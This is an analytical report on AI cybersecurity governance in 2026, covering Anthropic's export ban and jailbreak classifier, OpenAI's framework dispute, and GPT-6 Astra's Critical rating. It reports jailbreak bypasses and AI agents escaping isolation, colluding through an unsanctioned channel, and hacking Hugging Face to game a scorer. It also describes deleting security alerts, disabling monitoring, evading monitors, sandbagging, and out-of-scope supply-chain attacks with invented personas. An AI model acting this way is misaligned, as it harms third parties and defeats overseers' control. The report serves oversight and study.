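Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He based the decision on the state of "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches someone who shouldn't have it. Department spokesman Benno Kass told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America in the lead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

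Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces his statement. According to DW, he wrote in his letter, which Reuters saw, that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited at first to a set of US organisations, although Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries.

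### The retest and the new classifier

While the models were offline, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tried eight models on the one exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the skills that distinguish Mythos-class models.

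The retest is good evidence that an attacker did not need Fable 5 to find the flaws in the report. It is weaker evidence of what the bypass could have done with harder software. Amazon's researchers may have stopped once they had proved their point, and a model that can find flaws no other model can might have found some if they had continued. Anthropic or an outside tester could have settled this by using the same bypass on programs with flaws that only Mythos 5 had found before and counting how many Fable 5 reported, but Anthropic describes no such test.

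Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

The repair is odd because requests blocked by the new classifier go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. Anthropic said in its June statement that public models could find them without any bypass. If that's right, the classifier took very little away from attackers. It may still stop people from using the bypass to reach Fable 5's stronger skills, which would matter if the bypass could do more than Amazon showed.

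Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that, days after the return, some users said coding had become more restricted and the model would not answer basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks.

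Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's experts thought well of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate on 12 June.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Software companies have an agreed way to score how serious a vulnerability is, but AI developers have none for jailbreaks. In July Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

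A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the first measure, capability gain, is zero, the reviewer stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The reviewer can raise the provisional level, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix or could be combined with others, but can't lower it.

The table applies the four measures to Amazon's finding. The last column is the author's reading, not an official rating.

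| Measure | What raises the score | Amazon's finding (author's reading) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets help beyond what existing tools offer, up to the point where even experts work much faster | Zero, if the retest is right, since weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Low to middling: it worked on several flaws but produced only one exploit |
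| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique needs little effort to turn it into an attack | Uncertain: Anthropic called the technique simple, but a list of flaws is not yet an attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Uncertain: Amazon reported it privately, but a simple technique is easy to rediscover |

On this reading the finding is CJS-0, and the other three rows don't count. That score depends entirely on Anthropic's retest. A reviewer who thought the bypass could also have uncovered flaws that other models couldn't find would give it a positive score for capability gain. The ease of the technique would then count against Anthropic, and the total could rise quickly. The administration and Anthropic could still disagree while using the same scale, but they would know their disagreement was about capability gain, which they could test.

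Anthropic measures that gain against the tools available at the time. It gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could detect it, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every scanner finds the flaw. OpenAI, by contrast, decides which risks to track by comparing them with tools from 2021, so its baseline is fixed.

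A moving baseline is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but less suited to judging how much the overall danger has grown. If every public model became able to write a certain kind of exploit, a jailbreak that unlocked it in one of them would score zero, even though attackers would have gained a great deal since the baseline was last set.

The draft scale also does not specify who scores a jailbreak. A developer whose product may be withdrawn has a strong interest in finding that a jailbreak added nothing. Researchers can report suspected jailbreaks through a programme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne, but Anthropic reviews the reports. An independent reviewer would make a low score more convincing. Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism. It does not appear to have published a later version as of late November 2026.

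### Whether one narrow bypass justifies a withdrawal

Anthropic mainly objected that the order set an impossible standard. No developer claims that its safeguards resist every jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models over a single narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex despite known universal jailbreaks, which are far more serious than a narrow bypass.

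In response, an administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Bypassing safeguards matters more when the underlying model is more dangerous, and in April Anthropic itself had considered this kind of model too dangerous for the public. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, made a similar point more bluntly, noting that Anthropic had marketed Fable 5 as the safe version and that someone had got round the restriction within days. He did not discuss how much the bypass yielded.

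Officials also had to decide before anyone could know how widely the technique worked, and a narrow bypass might be the first sign of a wider one. Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls or rents, so it could have paused access for a day or two, tested the technique on harder targets and then restored access. A pause would have done far less harm than a real flaw in the safeguards. This seems to be the best argument against Anthropic's conduct on 12 June, if officials did give it the details and a few hours to respond.

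But it's an argument for a short pause, and the order had no end date and no published conditions for lifting it. It kept Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks. It was also badly matched to the problem, because foreigners lost access whether or not they had ever tried a jailbreak, while an American criminal could have kept using the model if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones.

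The order also covered Mythos 5, the model without the cyber blocks. Glasswing's members already had access to it, so a way around Fable 5's blocks gave them nothing new. Suspending their access for two weeks did not fix the bypass, and it stopped them from using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in important software. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. French politicians cited the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI.

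Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. The risk seems real because Anthropic had announced the release in advance and received no objection. Companies that test each other's models may also become more cautious if a private bug report can lead to a competitor's product being pulled from the market overnight.

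On the public evidence, the finding justified an urgent investigation and perhaps a brief pause, but not a withdrawal. That evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, and the conclusion would change if the technique had exposed flaws that only Mythos-class models can find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so under a law with clear, technically grounded rules.

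### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told agencies to set up a voluntary system for testing powerful models before release. The White House had been about to sign a nearly identical draft in late May but abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

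Under the order, the National Security Agency measures models' cyber abilities with classified tests, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government also helps the developer choose those partners. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that agencies had until 1 August to design this system.

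The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to handle the flaws that such models find. It would check reported vulnerabilities, avoid duplicate searches and decide which patches come first. This addresses the bottleneck that Glasswing had run into. Another provision calls on agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

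Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training their models to pass them and attackers from learning from them. But developers also can't tell in advance whether their models will be covered, and outsiders can't check whether the agency treats companies alike. The agency may share its assessments with developers, but the order does not require it to publish the threshold.

The testing section of Trump's AI cybersecurity order expressly creates no power to require a licence before a model's release. The Commerce Department still used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already described the order as voluntary in form but with a substantial system for government review. After the ban, an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first. Another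 person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime".

OpenAI faced the same pressure soon afterwards. It had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, and said such reviews were not sustainable.

To get Fable 5 released again, Anthropic offered commitments beyond what the order calls for from any company. It promised to give government testers early access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks to officials, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and join the clearinghouse. These promises apply only to Anthropic, which asked for binding rules that would apply equally to its competitors.

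## Whether the High rating requires safeguards inside the company

A model with strong hacking skills can cause harm inside the company that built it, and OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against this among its requirements for models rated High in cybersecurity. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a watchdog group accused the company of skipping those safeguards and breaking a new California law.

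### How hacking skill weakens a developer's own controls

Developers use sandboxes, access rules and monitoring programs to contain the models they test. Any of this software can have vulnerabilities, just as the library's website did. A model that can break into other people's networks may therefore be able to escape its developer's network.

To cause harm inside the company, a model with strong cyber skills would also have to act against the company's wishes, either because of a fault in its training or because an attacker had subverted it. It would usually also have to keep going for a long time without human direction, an ability OpenAI calls long-range autonomy. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says such a model might, for example, copy itself out of the company or sabotage research.

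GPT-5.3-Codex had already shown some of the skill on OpenAI's cyber range, where it deleted the security alerts it had set off. In a real company, this would hide an intrusion from the people watching for one. Testers had given it the goal it was pursuing, so the episode is weak evidence about whether it would act against its developer.

### SB 53 and the Midas Project's complaint

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires major AI developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they are following it. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). This threshold is far below the level of harm that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers.

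The law largely lets companies choose their own safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. But a company that breaks a promise in its published plan can violate the law, with penalties that could run into millions of dollars.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, but The Midas Project alleged that the company did not appear to have put the required misalignment safeguards in place.

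The disputed rule applies to "large-scale internal deployment", so whether it covers GPT-5.3-Codex depends on how widely employees used the model, not on its release to customers. OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale" or say how many employees used the model. It does say it monitored the model as part of a system covering all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, which suggests that internal use was substantial.

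### Two readings of the framework

Four passages in OpenAI's framework are relevant to the dispute. The list of safeguards for a High cyber rating requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy. The next column describes the risk that a model could bypass OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

A separate table covers abilities that OpenAI is still researching. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to complete, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to carry out a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The table lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category.

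An appendix lists five claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. It can claim that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, that it consistently applies human values, that it follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch harmful actions, or that the system gives it no way to do harm. To support the first claim, OpenAI is supposed to run tests showing that the model can't act alone.

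OpenAI said in the system card, published on the day of release, that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

| Passage | If a High rating is enough | If the model must also be autonomous |
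|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High | The rule applies as written | The reader has to add a condition from the next column |
| Description of the risk | It gives the reason for the rule | It limits the rule |
| Table of research abilities | Every High model needs a report | Only an autonomous High model needs one |
| Claims in the appendix | OpenAI can argue in its report that the model lacks autonomy | OpenAI can skip the report if it decides that the model lacks autonomy |

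The framework's wording gives OpenAI's reading some support. The framework calls its safeguards "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that comes from the model itself involves long-range autonomy. The research table also seems to list responses to capabilities that a model already has. Its entry on models that undermine their safeguards refers to "the discovered capability", which would make little sense if OpenAI hadn't found the capability yet.

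But this reading doesn't explain why the safeguards column leaves out such an important condition. That column limits one requirement to external deployment and another to large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could easily have limited this one to autonomous models. The reading also makes the appendix's claim about autonomy largely unnecessary for cybersecurity, because a model without autonomy would never need the safeguards that the claim is meant to support.

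The stricter reading seems better because it fits all four passages. On that reading, the High rating triggers the requirement, the danger from autonomous models is the reason for it, and OpenAI can meet it by showing that a particular model isn't autonomous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, reached a similar view, saying the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

### Whether OpenAI could rule out autonomy

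Even on its own reading of the safeguard requirement, OpenAI needed good grounds for saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability. It relied instead on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

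OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy also fits poorly with its cyber rating. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High partly because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate an entire cyber operation. It is therefore hard to see how OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. Long-range autonomy isn't identical to automating a cyber operation, since it includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, which OpenAI's cyber tests didn't cover. But OpenAI wrote that the results on its cyber range suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

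OpenAI therefore applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It assumed the model had a dangerous level of hacking skill because its tests couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it treated the lack of a demonstration as sufficient, although its tests were weaker.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI another reason for caution. It instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage other AI models, for instance by planting hidden behaviour in them. The model averaged 0.88 out of 1 when only the best of ten attempts at each task counted, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

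Apollo's results don't show that the model would sabotage OpenAI's research on its own initiative. The tasks were short, and Apollo didn't test whether the model could hide its work from realistic monitoring. In separate tests, Apollo found low but nonzero rates of covert deception.

OpenAI had started monitoring internally deployed models about five months earlier, and the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to act against its developer. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so a model could do harm before anyone saw the warning. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

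If the stricter reading is right and internal use was large-scale, OpenAI probably broke its own rule. There is no public evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex caused harm inside the company, so the breach would be procedural. Still, SB 53 depends on companies following procedures they wrote themselves. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by changing the framework before the release, as the Midas Project argued it should have. OpenAI promised in February to clarify the rule in a later version, but does not appear to have published one by late November.

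### The Frontier Governance Framework and the EU's rules

Since May 2026, OpenAI has relied on its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework's harm thresholds are close to the law's.

It also sorts cyber risk into three tiers. Tier 1 covers models that give attackers material help with known methods, a level the Preparedness Framework no longer has. Tier 2 repeats most of the definition of High and adds that the model gives small organisations substantial "uplift". Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical.

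The new framework is vaguer about internal use. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around oversight. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations but doesn't list required safeguards for each tier. The Midas Project's argument would be harder to make under this framework, because it has no clear counterpart to the disputed rule. But OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practices, so a regulator might still argue that the company misled the public if it ignored the older one.

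The same document covers the European Union's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The act has required the most advanced developers to adopt a safety policy of this kind since August 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*.

Under the EU's rules, cyber offence is a "systemic" risk that developers of the most capable models have to assess and mitigate. OpenAI describes it as the risk that a model enables large, sophisticated attacks by making them easier to carry out or more damaging. OpenAI covers loss of control separately, including the risk that a model evades its developer's controls.

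This separation lets a company examine whether a model might escape without first deciding whether its hacking skill is High. However, OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The second tier requires a model to match human experts on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, so a model could have the hacking skill to escape a badly built sandbox well before it reached that tier.

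### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. They were supposed to be isolated from the internet but exploited an unknown flaw to get out. They then used stolen credentials and another unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

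OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

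According to early reports, the agents were trying to steal the test answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. In either case, they attacked another company to do better at their assigned task, and no one had told them to attack it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and said that agents could now get around technical controls and work together through unapproved channels.

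This closely matches the risk described in the Preparedness Framework, in which a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy gets past its sandbox. Johnston saw it as a reason to reopen the February dispute. He told Nolan that OpenAI had said then that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but the model that attacked Hugging Face clearly had it, "so where are the safeguards now?"

By July, OpenAI already knew that its newer models could work alone for long periods. The day before it announced its role in the attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. Employees had used the model under monitoring, and it had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then let employees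 use the model again.

The attack involved newer models, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex. The disputed rule may not have covered the evaluation either, because it concerns internal deployment. In a November account of its safeguards, OpenAI distinguishes deployment, in which employees use a model for practical work, from research, which includes testing. If the same distinction applied in July, neither reading of the rule would have covered the test that went wrong. A better rule would cover any setting in which a capable model can run programs, however the company classifies it.

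Calvin and Johnston also thought that the models might have reached Critical, which could have required OpenAI to halt development. Johnston acknowledged that this was open to dispute because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels". A break-in at one company also doesn't involve "many" systems, although a novel attack on a hardened target would be enough to meet the threshold.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the Critical threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the oversight of its board's safety committee, and would publish a technical report.

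OpenAI has since gone further than the stricter reading of its February rule requires. By November it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, including those of models that lack autonomy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of this new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, which gives a developer a strong reason to interpret an unclear requirement narrowly.

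### California's lawsuit

In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. The attack on Hugging Face later led several states to criticise OpenAI, in a letter released on 4 August, for failing to confirm that its test environment was really isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). It also led California to open a formal investigation and subpoena the company around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

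California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI removes protections from models during experiments. Removing them can be legitimate, because refusals would prevent testers from seeing some of a model's abilities, but a model without those protections needs stronger containment.

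The state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents its employees were using had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique of the framework, had raised the worry that models would undermine their safeguards and that this might be hard to notice. The disclosure makes monitoring alone a weaker answer to the February complaint, because a model with High cyber skills may be able to switch it off.

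California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). These penalties would be a small sum for OpenAI unless the court counted very many violations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

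The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. As of late November 2026, the state does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. A court could therefore decide whether OpenAI tested its models safely without deciding what the High rating required in February.

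## GPT-6 Astra, the first model rated Critical

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model and the first that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI had been selling Astra for about ten weeks when California sued the company in November.

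OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives much the same reason for the August decision as the company had given for its treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex. After a few days of internal tests, and drawing on expert judgement, OpenAI could not rule out the higher rating. In February it had stopped there, but this time it kept testing and found 25 days later that the higher rating applied.

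### A perfect score that OpenAI discounted

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build an exploit. Graders give partial credit for progress and full credit if any of five attempts lets the model run its own code. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried.

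OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because the flaws were public and Astra's training data may have included descriptions of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw in the same software and exploited that instead.

OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used far less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. This is better evidence than the perfect score because Astra can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

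Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests, some of which Irregular ran independently.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what programs do without their source code (OpenAI, best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software similar to what OpenAI uses in its own systems (OpenAI) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (Irregular) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
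| Long simulated attacks, solved at least once (Irregular) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Long simulated attacks, average success rate (Irregular) | 59% | 27% |

### The browser and the operating system

OpenAI's own experts then set Astra to work on widely used, hardened software. They gave it a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and web access, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

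After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack on a browser from several zero-days. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. When someone opened a web file, the finished exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in an operating system and use one to give an ordinary account full control.

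These tests avoid the main weakness of the February evidence, which came mostly from prepared exercises. But OpenAI says it ran "several" such evaluations and describes only two, and readers would need to know if Astra failed on other systems. OpenAI has withheld the product names while the flaws may remain unpatched, so outsiders cannot yet check its claims.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's and Irregular's results could both be right, since OpenAI may have given Astra more time and computing power, or Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly.

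### Whether Astra meets the definition

OpenAI doesn't specify which of the two conditions for a Critical rating Astra met, but its informal summary describes the first, which concerns zero-day exploits.

| Condition | Evidence in September | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention | Exploits for a browser and an operating system; Irregular's zero-days in other products | Two hardened systems are hardly "many", and experts had to point Astra to the right version of the browser |
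| New strategies for attacking hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal | Long simulated attacks; exploits that Astra planned itself | No whole attack on a defended organisation, and a success rate of only 52% at evading detection |

The experts' request about the browser was a small intervention, and Astra did all the technical work. The requirement of "many" systems is a bigger problem for the first condition. Astra's ability to break many other systems is a plausible prediction from its success against a leading browser and an operating system, but it was not demonstrated. On the second condition, Irregular had measured GPT-5.3-Codex at 53% on evasion in February. Unless Irregular has since made its challenges harder, Astra was much better than GPT-5.3-Codex at breaking in but no better at staying hidden.

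AISI provided better evidence for the second condition on 1 December. Its new cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. AISI planted no route through the network and gave the models only the goal of taking administrative control of the research systems. The models invented techniques when existing ones failed.

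Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A model with a 76% chance of success would complete 11 runs in a row only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 76%. AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

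The attacks were not quite end to end, however, because a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. The range's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' main defences for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

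OpenAI was right to apply the Critical rating. The September evidence didn't quite meet either condition as literally written, but it came from real, current software, and waiting for a complete attack on a defended company would have been reckless. The December result makes it much more plausible that Astra meets the second condition, although AISI still hasn't tested the model against people trying to stop it.

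### Protection against malicious users

OpenAI named two ways Astra could cause severe harm. Malicious users might use it to attack hardened systems, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody asked for. For the first, the company considered three scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

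Astra's own training is one layer of protection. In tests of jailbreaks for prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison is biased in Astra's favour, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to get past earlier models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise its training examples, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. On the live service, the classifiers would have to catch the roughly one prompt in 12 that still got through.

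For users outside trusted access, OpenAI's monitor blocks large-scale vulnerability searches and multi-step exploit development. For riskier uses, the activation classifiers introduced with GPT-5.6 can also pause an answer while a second check tests whether it is harmful. Pausing is safer than the blocks on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which could take effect after the user had received part of the answer.

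OpenAI applies a stricter version of Astra's refusal rules to accounts it considers higher risk, excluding most of the dual-use help that other users receive. The company also monitors more of these users' activity together, which partly addresses attackers who split a campaign into harmless-looking steps. But this broader monitoring seems to start only once an account looks risky, which splitting a campaign is meant to prevent.

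Four private companies tried to jailbreak the whole system and were told which safeguards had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that OpenAI considered serious, meaning one that unlocked prohibited help without making the model much worse at exploits. OpenAI's own automated search, which could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard rules, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI says it has added protections against them and continues to test those protections.

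### Protection against the model

The second danger OpenAI described had already occurred in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says that Astra wasn't involved and that later tests suggest its normal customer safeguards would have prevented the attack. If so, the agents were most dangerous during OpenAI's own testing, when those safeguards were off.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back future Astra versions' larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The largest of these runs restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

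OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of Astra, restricted its network access and began requiring it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely. A system monitors every internal use of Astra with tools and alerts staff, who can stop the work.

A similar system monitors customers' use of Astra. It reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) as well as its actions, and can pause or end a task. Because the system runs alongside the model, some harm may occur before it intervenes. It also can't automatically pause certain API requests, because they arrive separately and it can't link them into one conversation.

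Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought and sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers asked it to sabotage work. In a related test, researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

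Monitoring often works better when the monitor can see the model's actions. When Astra attacked a planted target on instruction, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught every case. But a model that deliberately underperforms takes few suspicious actions, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch this reliably. That makes a low score from a future model less reassuring, but it doesn't undermine Astra's Critical rating, because a model can't fake a working exploit by holding back.

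### AISI's attacks and OpenAI's claim about scope

OpenAI said Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. On 28 September AISI published a test in which Astra went out of scope more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

AISI simulated difficult security exercises in which previous attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Other language models stood in for the network, so Astra could not reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented people to deceive the software's developers. AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block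 such attacks.

Other published counts come from different tests.

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations, published on 28 September |
| 60 of 499 for Astra (12%) | Out-of-scope attacks in AISI's simulations when the instructions didn't mention the internet, published by OpenAI on 3 September |
| 2 of 500 for Astra (0.4%) | The same behaviour when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly |
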